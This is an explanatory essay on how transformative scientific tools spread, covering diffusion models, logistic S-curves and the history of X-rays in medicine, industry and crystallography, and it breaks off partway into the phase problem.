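# How transformative scientific tools spread, from X-rays and penicillin to AI

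## What it means for a scientific tool to spread

Scientific tools are the instruments, substances, techniques and programs that come out of research and that researchers, doctors and engineers use in their work. Most serve a single speciality, but a few, such as X-rays, penicillin and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA many times), changed work in many fields. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence cite these tools as precedents, some to predict slow change and others to predict fast change. Both kinds of forecast depend on how long the older tools took to spread, which varies a great deal with what one counts as the beginning and the end.

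Economists and sociologists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a tool among the people and organisations that could use it. The economist Bronwyn Hall wrote in *Innovation and Diffusion* (2004) that innovation would have little social or economic impact without diffusion. Hall and Khan begin *Adoption of New Technology* (2003) by contrasting invention, which often looks like a single event, with diffusion, which usually looks continuous and rather slow.

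### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Writers on technology usually divide its history into three stages: invention, innovation and diffusion. Fagerberg (2003), in *Innovation*, defines invention as the first occurrence of an idea for a new product or process, and innovation as the first commercialisation of that idea. Diffusion is the spread that follows. Hall defines innovation slightly more widely, as the first "public" use of a new product, process or practice. This definition works better for scientific tools, because researchers often build new equipment themselves and give away the instructions for making it.

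Several decades can pass between invention and innovation. Fagerberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an aircraft but lacked adequate materials, production skills and, above all, an engine. These missing things are complements, meaning anything a tool needs before it produces benefits, such as trained staff, new workflows, data, factories or rules.

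According to Hall, complements such as training, learning and extra equipment account for more of the cost of adoption than the purchase price does. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that a firm's full cost of adopting networked computer systems was about ten times the cost of the hardware. The need for complements slows diffusion by making adoption more expensive. It also delays the benefits for those who have already bought the technology, because retraining people and reorganizing work take time.

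The three stages are convenient but somewhat suspect, because the thing that spreads keeps changing. According to Godin's *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (2013), economists began to write such sequences in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The scheme has since drawn far less criticism than the better-known "linear model" that runs from basic research to development. Fagerberg quotes a 1986 warning by Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg, who thought it a serious mistake to give an innovation one precise date of entry into the economy, since later improvements may matter more than the original. Older technologies also improve, which can delay the spread of new ones. Sailing ships, for example, became much more productive during the nineteenth century under pressure from their competitors.

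### Five dates

For almost any tool one can ask for at least five dates, which histories and forecasts often confuse:

- discovery, when someone first observes the effect or works out the method;
- first practical use, when someone first does a real job with it, beyond showing that it works;
- general availability, when people who had no part in developing it can buy it, make it or get access to it;
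- routine use, when those people use it as a matter of course in the cases it suits, as opposed to owning it or trying it;
- measurable effect on results, when patients recover more often, or laboratories solve problems sooner, by an amount that someone can detect.

How quickly X-rays spread depends on how spread is defined. By 1900, five years after their discovery, medical writers widely described them as essential for finding fractures. But Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, found from patient records that X-rays did not become a regular part of hospital care until decades later. When asked whether the images had improved treatment, Howell called that a much harder question.

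Different factors determine the length of each interval. How soon a discovery is put to use depends partly on whether anyone nearby has a problem it solves. General availability depends on manufacture, price and sometimes regulation, and routine use depends on training, payment and how an organisation divides its work. An effect on results can take longer still, or never come, if the tool speeds up a step other than the bottleneck, the slowest necessary step in the process.

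A treatment can come into wide use before there is evidence that it works. Doctors widely gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it was effective. Clot-dissolving drugs did have evidence that they worked, but they became a standard recommendation only six years after a review of that evidence. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) describes both cases in a review of 23 papers that measured delays in medical research. Few of the papers were comparable, because they measured delays between different points.

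In their review's title, Morris and colleagues mock the much-repeated statistic that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. Three separate works arrived at that number, but their agreement is close to meaningless because they measured different things. One measured from original research to implementation, another measured from a drug's discovery to its commercialisation, and the third traced citations back through generations of papers on newborn care. The first estimate was also a sum of durations from unrelated studies. One of those durations had a range of 6 to 13 years, and when Morris and colleagues allowed for that range, the total became 17 to 23 years.

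A more careful scheme exists for medicine. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) narrowed nearly 200 possible markers to 11, which run from the submission of a research proposal to the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice. They mark a treatment's first use outside research separately from its becoming standard practice, so treating one early patient doesn't count as adoption by a whole health service. Most of the markers are events with a documented date, but standard practice is not, and they could specify only that its marker "will vary by intervention". Anyone writing a treatment's history therefore has to choose how much use counts as routine. None of the 11 markers records an improvement in patients' health.

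### The S-curve

When researchers plot the share of users against time, the result is typically an S-curve: adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near a ceiling. The usual formula for it is the logistic, which Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted to the spread of a new kind of maize seed across the United States:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-(a + bt)}}$$

Here P is the percentage of possible users (or fields, or patients) that the tool has reached at time t, and e is the constant 2.718. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption settles. It often lies below 100 per cent: electric motors levelled off at around 90 per cent of the power used in American manufacturing, presumably, Hall suggests, because other motors suited some specialised uses better. The number b sets how steeply the curve rises. The number a slides the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape.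 The speed of adoption at any moment is

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = b\,P\left(1 - \frac{P}{K}\right)$$

so growth is slow at first because there are few users, and slow at the end because there is little room left. It peaks at half the ceiling.

Suppose a new kind of microscope goes on sale in year 0, and 80 per cent of biology laboratories could eventually use one. Let K = 80, a = −4 and b = 0.5 per year.

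| Year | a + bt | Laboratories with the microscope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.4% |
| 4 | −2 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 12 | 2 | 70.5% |
| 16 | 4 | 78.6% |

Rearranging the formula as ln(P/(K − P)) = a + bt shows how long the main part of the spread takes. At 10 per cent of the ceiling (8 per cent of laboratories), the left side equals ln(1/9), or −2.2. At 90 per cent of the ceiling (72 per cent of laboratories), it equals ln 9, or +2.2. Between these points bt grows by about 4.4, which takes 4.4/b years. With b = 0.5 that is 8.8 years, from about year 3.6 to year 12.4. With b = 1 it would be 4.4 years. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) gives a similar rule, that a slope of 1 means four years from 12 to 88 per cent.

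The time from 10 to 90 per cent depends only on b, so a tool can arrive very late in a field or country and then spread there very fast. The time between a tool's invention and its first use in a given place is called the adoption lag. Slopes vary widely in practice. Hall reports that the clothes washer took over 40 years to go from a quarter of American households to three quarters, while the video recorder took less than ten. If the ceiling was all households, b was below 0.06 for the washer and above 0.2 for the recorder.

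Early figures give very little information about the ceiling, which makes it hard to forecast a tool that is still spreading. Suppose the microscope would eventually reach only 40 per cent of laboratories, with a = −3.3 and the same b. The share would be 1.4 per cent in year 0, 3.6 per cent in year 2 and 8.6 per cent in year 4, compared with 1.4, 3.8 and 9.5 per cent on the original assumptions. The two cases would be very hard to distinguish in the first few years with a survey of ordinary quality, although the original ceiling is twice as high.

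P also depends on what is being counted. Almost no farmers in Griliches's data planted all their fields with the new seed in the first year they tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried it was much higher than the share of land planted with it. The share of land is closer to intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a tool (the share of patients, experiments or working hours it is used for). The table above fully counts a laboratory that owns the microscope, even if the laboratory uses it only twice a year.

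The S shape also doesn't explain why people adopted when they did. Hall describes two standard accounts, both of which produce an S. In one, users differ in how much they stand to gain, so those with the most to gain buy first and others follow as the price falls. In the other, users may all gain equally but hear about the tool at different times, mostly from each other. The two accounts call for different remedies. Publicity does little for people who know the tool well but find it too expensive. A subsidy would help them, but it would do little for people who have never heard of the tool. Even people who know about the tool and can afford it may be right to wait while its benefits remain uncertain, because the money and effort spent on switching are hard to recover.

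In *The Diffusion of Innovations*, Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue that forcing every case into a logistic curve makes cases hard to compare and can badly bias the estimates. They propose measuring speed by Gini's mean difference, the expected gap between the adoption dates of two users picked at random, which assumes no particular curve. Griliches had called the logistic only a "summary device", to be treated in the same spirit as an average. He also pointed out that the sum of several logistic curves is not usually logistic. This matters for tools that enter many fields, because each field has its own starting date and ceiling.

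### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

A separate literature covers tools that enter many fields. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) popularized the term "general-purpose technology" in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1995. To qualify, a technology must be used in many sectors, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use it. Electric motors and microprocessors are the standard examples.

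The last criterion helps explain why a general-purpose technology can spread slowly even where everyone agrees that it is useful. Better motors make it worth redesigning factories, and redesigned factories increase demand for better motors, so progress on each side raises the return to progress on the other. But no single industry collects all the gain from its own work. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, explain that each side therefore tends to invest too little unless something coordinates them.

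A method of invention is a technique that makes it easier to produce many new inventions or discoveries, as opposed to a single product. The idea comes from Griliches, who described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing" because breeders had to use the technique afresh to create a suitable variety for each locality. Farmers could not adopt hybrid corn until someone had bred a variety for their region, so the wait before then should not be counted as slow adoption.

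A tool can belong to one of the two categories, both or neither. Cockburn and colleagues count the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for research, as a method of invention that transformed biomedical work but has no obvious relevance to energy or aerospace. Digital computing was both a method of invention and general in its uses. Many research tools are neither, and make an existing procedure cheaper or better. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in science*, use the phrase "general method of invention" for tools that belong to both categories, and apply it to neural networks, the technique behind most current AI.

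The same object can also be classified differently depending on who uses it. Lenses had direct economic value in spectacles, as Cockburn and colleagues observe, and in microscopes and telescopes they opened new domains of inquiry. An X-ray tube, like a microscope, is an instrument that lets people see what the eye cannot. In a hospital, it shows a doctor a patient's broken bone, and its value lies in that patient's care. Aimed at a crystal, it reveals how the atoms are arranged, which other researchers can build on. The rays are a natural phenomenon, so what spread was the tube, along with its power supply, photographic plates and people who could operate the equipment.

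Penicillin also had two sets of users, researchers and doctors. Alexander Fleming, the bacteriologist who discovered it in 1928, soon found a use for it in the laboratory. It stopped many common bacteria from growing on a culture plate but spared the species then known as *Bacillus influenzae*, which made that species much easier to isolate. Biologists still add penicillin to cell cultures to keep bacteria out. A crude broth from the mould was enough for Fleming's plates, but using penicillin as a medicine required purification, factories and trials in patients, none of which it had in 1929.

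## X-rays in hospitals and industry, 1895 to the 1930s

The physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen discovered X-rays at the University of Würzburg on 8 November 1895. He was passing electricity through a glass tube that held very little gas when a coated screen some distance away began to glow, even though cardboard covered the tube. Invisible rays were causing the glow. They passed through card, wood and flesh, while bone and metal cast shadows, and they left marks on photographic plates. Röntgen submitted a paper on 28 December. When the printed copies came back on 31 December, he sent them to colleagues with nine X-ray pictures.

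Uwe Busch reconstructs the following weeks almost day by day in the European Society of Radiology's *The Story of Radiology* (2013). The table below combines his dates with one from Theerman, in *See-Through Science*, and one from *The First X-Ray Experiment in America?* (1930), the astronomer Edwin Frost's memoir of his experiments.

| Date in 1896 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | A Vienna newspaper, *Die Presse*, prints the first report |
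| 7 January | The *New York Sun* puts the story on its front page |
| 8 January | A New York doctor writes to Röntgen asking for pictures |
| 10 January | The physiologist Sigmund Exner tells Vienna's physicians about the rays and asks a colleague to send patients |
| 17 January | Exner presents a picture of the blood vessels in a dead hand, which took 57 minutes to expose |
| 19 January | A doctor in Graz finds a needle in a girl's hand that a surgeon had failed to locate |
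| End of January | A doctor in Munich X-rays a forearm, with a 12-minute exposure |
| 3 February | Frost X-rays a boy's broken forearm at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire |

Physicists could copy the experiment this quickly because their laboratories already had the parts. Dartmouth's laboratory had many vacuum tubes, a set of batteries and a large induction coil, which raised the batteries' voltage enough to drive current through a tube. Frost began testing the tubes based on newspaper rumours, before he received the issue of *Nature* with the translation of Röntgen's paper. He laid a photographic plate in its holder under a tube, put small objects on top, and gave the plate to the local photographer to develop.

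The best tube was one that Johann Puluj of Vienna had designed in the early 1880s to demonstrate phosphorescence. Frost had no doubt that similar tubes had been producing X-rays unnoticed in classroom demonstrations for more than a dozen years. The equipment was already widespread before the discovery, so people only needed to hear about it. Dartmouth adopted X-rays 87 days after the discovery and 29 days after the first newspaper report.

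In 1896, 49 books and pamphlets and 1,044 scientific essays on X-rays appeared, by a count that Busch takes from Röntgen's biographer Otto Glasser. Interest in X-rays was well ahead of their use. Most early successes involved hands and forearms, which are thin, bony and easy to hold still. The Boston doctor Francis Williams published chest X-rays in April 1896, but they had taken an hour's exposure and were blurred. Equipment improved quickly. Firms were making special X-ray tubes by the spring, and in May the surgeon Hermann Gocht cut an exposure from 45 seconds to 5.

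Some doctors were still disappointed. The Heidelberg surgeon Oskar Vulpius wrote in late July 1896 that the initial enthusiasm was fading (Warwick 2005, *X-rays as Evidence in German Orthopedic Surgery, 1895–1900*). Doctors had found the apparatus difficult to obtain, build and operate, and for most bone conditions the pictures only confirmed what they could already feel. Howell calls the early machines cheap and easy to use, but this was less true for a clinic than for a physicist photographing a hand. Albert Hoffa, a leading orthopaedic surgeon in Röntgen's town, waited several months for his apparatus and then could not get a usable picture of a child's hip until he had a more powerful tube.

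### Pennsylvania Hospital, 1897 to 1925

Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia bought an X-ray machine in 1897 and assigned someone to run it. To find out how much doctors used it, Howell systematically sampled 400 patient records from each of four years. Many Americans with a broken leg in 1900 would have struggled to reach an X-ray machine, but the hospital's patients were already in the same place as one, so distance cannot explain why a patient there did not have an X-ray.

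| Year | Share of all patients who had an X-ray | Share of fracture patients who had an X-ray | Fracture patients behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.3% (0.4–3.0) | 8.7% (1.0–28.0) | 2 of 23 |
| 1909 | 7.0% (4.7–9.9) | 50% (26.0–74.0) | 9 of 18 |
| 1920 | 16.8% (13.4–20.6) | 100% (76.8–100) | 14 of 14 |
| 1925 | 25.3% (21.0–29.8) | 85.7% (57.1–98.2) | 12 of 14 |

The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly the range of true rates consistent with the sample. Howell's article does not give counts of fracture patients, so the last column shows the whole numbers that reproduce his percentages and, to within rounding, his intervals.

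These samples are very small. The rise between 1900 and 1909 is probably real, because a gap that wide would appear less than 1 per cent of the time if the true rate had not changed. The apparent fall between 1920 and 1925 amounts to two patients, too few to show a change. The figures for all patients are much more reliable. If anything, they understate how far X-rays had spread among the seriously ill, because more and more people were staying overnight to have their tonsils removed. Without those patients, the share in 1925 rises from 25 to 33 per cent. Howell found a similar pattern at the New York Hospital.

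At first, patients who did get an X-ray waited a mean of 10 to 12 days after admission. By 1925 the median wait was well under a day. A few very long waits can raise a mean without affecting a median, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but this could hardly account for the whole difference. The University of Pittsburgh's *Influence of business practices pervasive in hospital development* (1997) describes a lecture in which Howell gave the example of a man who arrived with a broken leg on 7 January 1902 and had his X-ray on 25 January. Howell infers that doctors in the early years had already decided on the diagnosis and treatment, and just wanted to see what the fracture looked like. If he is right, even the 8.7 per cent for 1900 overstates how much they relied on X-rays.

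Routine use for fractures therefore began at this hospital sometime between 1909 and 1920, 14 to 25 years after the discovery and 12 to 23 years after the hospital bought its machine. People now cite this delay to argue against predictions that AI will spread quickly, so its cause matters.

### Organisation or equipment?

Howell's explanation is mainly about how the hospital organised its work. From 1897 to 1909 the chief medical resident ran the X-ray machine, along with other equipment and duties. In 1910 and 1911 the outgoing chief resident stayed on for an extra year to run it. In 1912 the hospital gave the job to David Bowen, who made a career of it. Bowen had his own department and space, and from 1919 an assistant. He also kept a percentage of the fees from paying patients, a small but growing minority, so he had a financial reason to encourage colleagues to send him patients.

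In the same years, hospitals began to record test results on standard forms with a set place for each item, which made a missing result obvious. They also adopted cost accounting from industry. In 1902 the University of Michigan Hospital's whole budget fit on one sheet of paper. With accounts that crude, administrators could not tell what an X-ray department cost or earned, and Howell blames this for long arguments over whether X-rays were worth the money.

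A rival explanation is that early X-ray tubes were worse than later ones. The older tubes needed a little gas in them to work. According to ORAU's *X-Ray and Gas Discharge Tubes*, gas ions knocked metal off the electrodes, and the metal settled on the glass and absorbed some of the gas. The tube's resistance therefore rose with use until it was unusable.

The American physicist William Coolidge solved this problem in 1913 with a tube that contained almost no gas and got its electrons from a heated filament. He first noted the idea in his laboratory notebook on 12 December 1912, according to the Health Physics Society's *William D. Coolidge Invented the Modern X-Ray Tube 100 Years Ago* (2012). ORAU's *Coolidge X-Ray Tubes* explains that a hotter filament emits more electrons, and that the speed at which they strike the target sets the maximum energy of the X-rays. An operator could thus control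 the quantity of X-rays through the filament and their penetrating power through the voltage.

The Coolidge tube was probably not the main reason X-rays came into use for fractures, because half of the fracture patients in Howell's sample for 1909 had an X-ray, four years before the tube existed. *The Pancoast Era*, a history of radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, records that another hospital in the same city had three induction coils in constant use by 1903 and a full line of tubes by early 1904. These figures do not give the share of patients who had an X-ray, but they show that the older tubes could support a working department. Pennsylvania Hospital could have bought the same equipment.

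Howell's data cannot separate the two explanations after 1909, however, because he sampled no year between 1909 and 1920, and Bowen's appointment, the Coolidge tube and the First World War all fall in that gap. The explanations also overlap, since having someone whose job was X-rays led to better equipment: the first of the two residents who stayed on promptly declared the old machine obsolete and insisted on a new one.

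Better tubes probably mattered more for patients without fractures. In 1925 about 100 of the 400 sampled patients had an X-ray, and only 12 of those had broken bones, so most of the growth in X-ray use after 1909 must have come from other conditions. Many of these would have involved the chest or abdomen, where the rays pass through much more tissue than in a forearm.

Neither explanation covers how much doctors needed the pictures. They could usually diagnose a fracture without an X-ray by holding the limb on either side of the suspected break and feeling whether the two parts moved independently, which hurt the patient but worked. German orthopaedic surgeons had a problem they could not solve by touch, and Warwick shows that they made X-rays indispensable within about three years, using the older tubes.

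Their problem was congenital dislocation of the hip, in which the ball of a child's thigh bone sits above its socket. Hoffa had introduced an operation to deepen the socket and put the ball back. In 1895 Adolf Lorenz of Vienna announced that he could move the ball into place by hand and keep it there with a plaster cast. Surgeons could judge the results only by watching how the child walked over months or years, unless the child died and they could examine the joint. Sceptics said the joints Lorenz had treated slipped out again by amounts too small to feel.

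The Berlin surgeon Julius Wolff saw that repeated X-rays of the same child could settle the argument over Lorenz's method. He presented his first pictures in September 1896. By April 1897 Hoffa, who used to bring his patients to surgical congresses, was showing a large series of X-rays instead. The pictures counted against Lorenz at first, because many of the joints he had treated had slipped. Further series showed that a joint could slip slightly, settle firmly near the socket and still work well. Surgeons also learned to spot unstable joints and treat them again. By the end of 1898 they generally preferred Lorenz's method, with X-rays to check the result.

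The same invention, with much the same tubes, became routine in one speciality by about 1898 and in the fracture care of a major American hospital more than a decade later. Dentistry took longer still. The German dentist Otto Walkhoff had his own back teeth X-rayed in mid-January 1896, with an exposure of about 25 minutes, but Martinez (2013) concludes from the writings of dentists and scientists that X-rays became established in American dentistry only by the 1950s. Organisation seems to me the better explanation for the fracture patients at Pennsylvania Hospital, but I would not generalise from them to X-rays as a whole.

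### From photographers to radiologists

Bowen's profession had not existed in 1895. At first many people regarded X-ray pictures as a kind of photography. *The Lancet* indexed its early articles on them under "New Photography", according to Keller, a historian of photography. Photographers turned portrait studios into X-ray studios, where they made pictures for doctors and sold sittings to the public. Other entrepreneurs set up stands in the street or at the opera house.

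Doctors gradually took over the work. Photographers sold customers a picture to take home, but radiologists argued that they were consultants and that patients were paying for an expert opinion on what the picture showed. Howell reports that some compared themselves to a doctor who does a blood count but does not hand over the blood smear. The argument had some substance, because an X-ray flattens a three-dimensional body into overlapping shadows, and even doctors trained in anatomy had trouble reading the early ones.

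The American Roentgen Ray Society was founded in 1900, when the profession was still small. In *Early X-ray workers* (2015), Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 270 medical X-ray users in 1900 and about 610 in 1903, and that Germany had roughly 700 to 1,200 between 1905 and 1908. Their method is one that biologists use to count wild animals. They took the names in a memorial book of people who died from radiation, and checked how many of those working at the time also appeared on the society's membership lists. If a list included a quarter of the known names, it presumably included about a quarter of all users.

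The estimates leave out photographers, beauty parlours that used X-rays to remove hair, and doctors who occasionally took X-rays but never joined a society. Even so, specialists seem to have been scarce. The United States had 4,359 hospitals by 1909, and even if the number of specialists grew steadily after 1903, most hospitals probably had no established X-ray specialist. A hospital could buy a machine in a day, but it could hire someone like Bowen only after enough people had made X-rays their career.

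### Castings and welds

The equipment was a much more serious obstacle in industry. Röntgen had X-rayed metal objects, including a shotgun, and the first inspection of a weld followed soon after his announcement. But early fluorescent screens produced dim, coarse images that revealed only large defects. Anderson (1988), in *Mr. Roentgen's Rays*, concludes that X-rays were not useful for testing materials until Coolidge's tube became available. Engineers were discussing several applications by 1919.

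At Watertown Arsenal, a US Army establishment in Massachusetts, H. Lester used X-rays to find cracks, gas holes and trapped sand in steel castings. His laboratory also used X-ray diffraction, a research method dating from 1912, to study the fine structure of metals. In *The X-Ray Testing of Metals at Watertown Arsenal* (1927), Lester put the cost of ordinary X-ray pictures at $1 to $5 each. A large casting often needed 40 or 50 of them, for a total of $40 to $250.

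At that price, routine inspection made sense for small or simple castings, and for large ones whose failure could cause a serious accident. Lester thought X-rays were most valuable when a foundry examined a few trial castings, found where the metal was shrinking or trapping gas, and changed the design or the pouring. The savings from fewer rejected castings then repaid the expense, often many times over. *Inspection of Welding Made by the Watertown Arsenal* (1931) describes how the arsenal later took a similar approach to welding, using X-rays to train welders as well as to check their work.

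Industrial X-rays also needed approval from the organisations that set safety requirements. In 1930 the US Navy agreed to accept X-ray examination as grounds for approving welds in boiler drums. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Lloyd's Register of Shipping and the British Admiralty soon approved it for high-grade pressure vessels too. Manufacturers had riveted thick boilers because they could not make reliable welds, according to Time's *X-Rays in Overalls*. An accepted way to check welds let them switch to welding, so part of the X-ray machine's value came from enabling a better way to build boilers.

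Approval in turn created demand for stronger machines. *High-Voltage X-rays in the Boiler Shop* (1943) describes how industrial equipment grew over about ten years from 200,000-volt machines, much like those in hospitals, to million-volt machines. The Navy began to require X-rays of its General Electric turbines in 1936. Industry thus took about 35 years to go from the first inspections to formal acceptance. It spent roughly half of that time waiting for a suitable tube and the other half working out methods, lowering the cost per useful result and persuading the authorities.

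### Injuries and the first protection rules

X-rays began harming users almost as early as they began helping them. In April 1896 John Daniel, a physicist in Nashville, reported hair loss after an hour-long exposure of the head, and a Berlin doctor described skin damage in a 17-year-old who had taken part in X-ray experiments. Serwer's *The Rise of Radiation Protection* (1976) found that these effects were widely known within months of the discovery of X-rays. Researchers reported sterility, changes in the blood and cancer in 1902 and 1903, and linked the rays to leukaemia shortly before the First World War, though most doctors did not recognise that danger until about 1920.

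Sensible advice was also available by 1896, when, according to Malone, Wolfram Fuchs of Chicago told users to keep exposures short and the tube at least 30 centimetres from the body. Many instead checked that a tube was working by putting a hand in front of it and looking for the glow. In 1898 Francis Williams assured a meeting of American physicians that there was no need for fear.

Part of the trouble was that the worst injuries took many years to appear. Kemerink and colleagues collected the histories of nearly 200 X-ray users who died of skin cancer. On average, chronic skin inflammation began 8 years after they first used X-rays, cancer or the loss of a finger came after 20 years, and death after 30. In 1911, a German doctor named Hesse had found an average of only 9 years from first use to cancer, but X-rays had then been in use for just 15 years, so he could not have seen the slower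 cases.

Some users went for years without symptoms and concluded that they were insensitive to the rays. They had often reduced their exposure long before their skin broke down, and stopping work at that point made little difference. Kemerink and colleagues could compare the lifespans of 182 victims with the life expectancy of the time, and found that they died about nine and a half years early on average.

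The risk of X-ray work fell long before there were formal rules. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of Germans and 24 per cent of Americans who took up the work in 1896 eventually died from it, compared with 1 to 2 per cent of those who started between 1900 and 1908. The estimates for 1896 are speculative because they assume that about the same number of people entered the field each year, but the fall is so large that better equipment and more careful habits probably saved many lives. In Germany between 1905 and 1908, the proportion of future victims was nearly three times as high among the engineers and manufacturers who supplied doctors as among the doctors themselves.

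Medical journals began regularly publishing advice on X-ray protection around 1902. The German Röntgen Society issued the first formal guidelines in 1913, 17 years after the first reports of injury, and its British counterpart followed in 1915. Britain set up a national protection committee in May 1921, with members from medical societies, the Institute of Physics and the National Physical Laboratory. An international commission followed in 1928.

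These were professional bodies, and governments mostly stayed out. Serwer argues that radiologists acted mainly when they felt that courts, newspapers or insurance companies threatened their profession. Without such pressure they were slow to limit the risks, even though they suffered much of the harm themselves. A monument to the victims carried 169 names when it was dedicated in Hamburg in 1936.

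A numerical limit on exposure took longer because it required an agreed unit. That unit, the roentgen, measures how strongly X-rays ionise air. The National Academies Press' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* dates the first international limit for workers, 0.2 roentgen a day, to 1934. The American committee halved that limit two years later.

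## X-rays as a research method, 1912 to the Protein Data Bank

Doctors had been using X-rays for 16 years before anyone used them to find out how atoms are arranged. This method, X-ray crystallography, began in physics, moved into mineralogy and chemistry, and produced its first picture of a protein only in 1957. Researchers could get X-ray tubes throughout that time, but those in each new field had to wait for something else, which was rarely the same thing that researchers in the previous field had needed.

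### Laue's experiment

In early 1912 physicists still disagreed about whether X-rays were waves or particles. The usual test for waves is diffraction. A grating, a surface ruled with fine, evenly spaced lines, sends light in a few definite directions, because waves from neighbouring lines reinforce each other there and cancel elsewhere. The spacing must be close to the wavelength. If X-rays were waves, their wavelength seemed to be about ten thousand times shorter than that of visible light, and Bragg and Bragg (1915), in *X Rays and Crystal Structure*, called a ruled grating that fine "unthinkable".

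Max Laue, a theorist at the University of Munich, thought of using a crystal instead. Paul Ewald, a doctoral student at the time, describes how this happened in *Laue's Discovery of X-ray Diffraction by Crystals*, published by the International Union of Crystallography. In late January 1912 Ewald asked Laue for advice on his thesis about light passing through a regular lattice of particles. Laue had not heard that crystals were thought to be regular inside, and he kept asking how far apart the particles were. Ewald said perhaps a five-hundredth or a thousandth of a wavelength of light, which was about the right spacing to diffract X-rays.

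Senior colleagues expected the experiment to fail because heat keeps atoms moving. Ewald later estimated that they had reason to expect movements of about 0.75 ångström (an ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), more than the supposed wavelength of X-rays. But trying the idea took little extra work, because Walter Friedrich, an assistant at the institute, was already setting up an X-ray tube for other work, and Paul Knipping, who had just finished a doctorate, offered to help.

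Physics World's *One amazing moment* (2012) dates the experiment to 21 April 1912. Friedrich and Knipping used a piece of copper sulphate they found in the laboratory. They first put the photographic plate between the tube and the crystal, and it showed nothing. They then put plates all around the crystal, and the one behind it showed rings of fuzzy spots. When they ground the crystal to powder, the rings disappeared.

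A physicist in 1900 could probably have done this with the equipment available, so the missing complement was a reason to try. Even a mistaken reason was enough. Laue's group believed the crystal would emit X-rays of its own, and *Disputed discovery* (2012) attributes the whole discovery to "misapprehensions".

### Bragg's law

William Lawrence Bragg, a 22-year-old physicist at Cambridge, found a simpler explanation of the spots. They became more elliptical as the plate moved away from the crystal, which is what would happen if flat mirrors inside the crystal were reflecting the beam. Bragg's own account, reprinted in IUCr's *The Immediate Sequels to Laue's Discovery*, identifies the mirrors as sheets of atoms. The reflection works as follows:

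1. Each atom in the beam scatters a small wave in all directions.
2. The waves from all the atoms in one flat sheet combine into a single reflected wave, which leaves at the same angle as the beam arrived.
3. Most of the beam passes through to the parallel sheets below, and each of those reflects a little too. A ray reflected by the second sheet travels further than one reflected by the first. The extra distance is d sin θ on the way in and d sin θ on the way out, where d is the distance between sheets and θ is the angle between the beam and the sheet.
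4. If the extra distance is a whole number of wavelengths, the crests line up and the reflection is strong. At other angles the waves from the many sheets cancel.

With λ for the wavelength and n for the whole number, the condition is Bragg's law:

$$n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

The diffraction pattern of rock salt, or sodium chloride, suggested that sodium and chlorine atoms alternate at the corners of small cubes with sides of length d, so each atom takes up a volume of d³. A mole of salt weighs 58.4 grams, contains 12.04 × 10²³ atoms and, at a density of 2.17 grams per cubic centimetre, fills 26.9 cubic centimetres. Dividing the volume by the number of atoms gives d³ = 2.24 × 10⁻²³ cubic centimetres, so d is 2.82 Å. Bragg and his father, the physicist William Henry Bragg, used 2.81 Å. They found that X-rays from a palladium target reflected strongly from the cube face at three angles, and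 each angle gives a value for the wavelength.

| n | θ | sin θ | λ = 2d sin θ / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9° | 0.1028 | 0.578 Å |
| 2 | 11.85° | 0.2054 | 0.577 Å |
| 3 | 18.15° | 0.3115 | 0.584 Å |

The three values agree to about 1 per cent. Once the wavelength is known, the same equation gives the spacing in any other crystal from the angles at which it reflects.

To locate the atoms within each repeating unit, the Braggs had to use the strengths of the reflections as well as the spacing. These strengths vary because waves from different atoms reinforce each other in some directions and nearly cancel in others. In iron pyrites, symmetry left only one number to determine. Bragg calculated the strengths that alternative models would produce and compared them with the measurements (Hendrickson, 2023, *Facing the phase problem*).

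The elder Bragg built an X-ray spectrometer, which measured the angle and strength of each reflection. By the end of 1913, he and his son had already analysed the structures of rock salt, diamond, fluorite, zinc blende and pyrites. According to Leeds University Library's *The earliest determinations of crystal structure*, a Cambridge demonstrator named Arthur Hutchinson supplied the good crystals they needed in secret because the professor of mineralogy had forbidden any specimen to leave the collection.

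War stopped the work in 1914. When Bragg gave his delayed Nobel lecture, *The diffraction of X-rays by crystals* (1922), researchers had still analysed very few crystals, all of simple composition. By then Debye and Scherrer in Germany and Hull in the United States had found a way to use powder, in which some of the tiny grains always lie at the angle needed for diffraction. This let researchers study materials that do not form large crystals, and Hull used powders to work out the structures of most metals.

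### The phase problem

Comparing models with measurements becomes hopeless when there are too many atoms to guess their positions. The largest structures solved by 1937 contained about 100 atoms, while the repeating unit in a crystal of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 12,000, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Prof. Dr. Max Ferdinand Perutz*.

A microscope doesn't require guesses, because its lens gathers the light that an object scatters and recombines it into an image. No lens can do this for the X-rays used in crystallography, so crystallographers have to do the recombining by calculation. They add up one wave for each reflection. Along a single direction, for a unit of length a that repeats, the density of electrons at position x is

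$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{a}\left[F_0 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}|F_h|\cos\left(\frac{2\pi h x}{a} - \varphi_h\right)\right]$$

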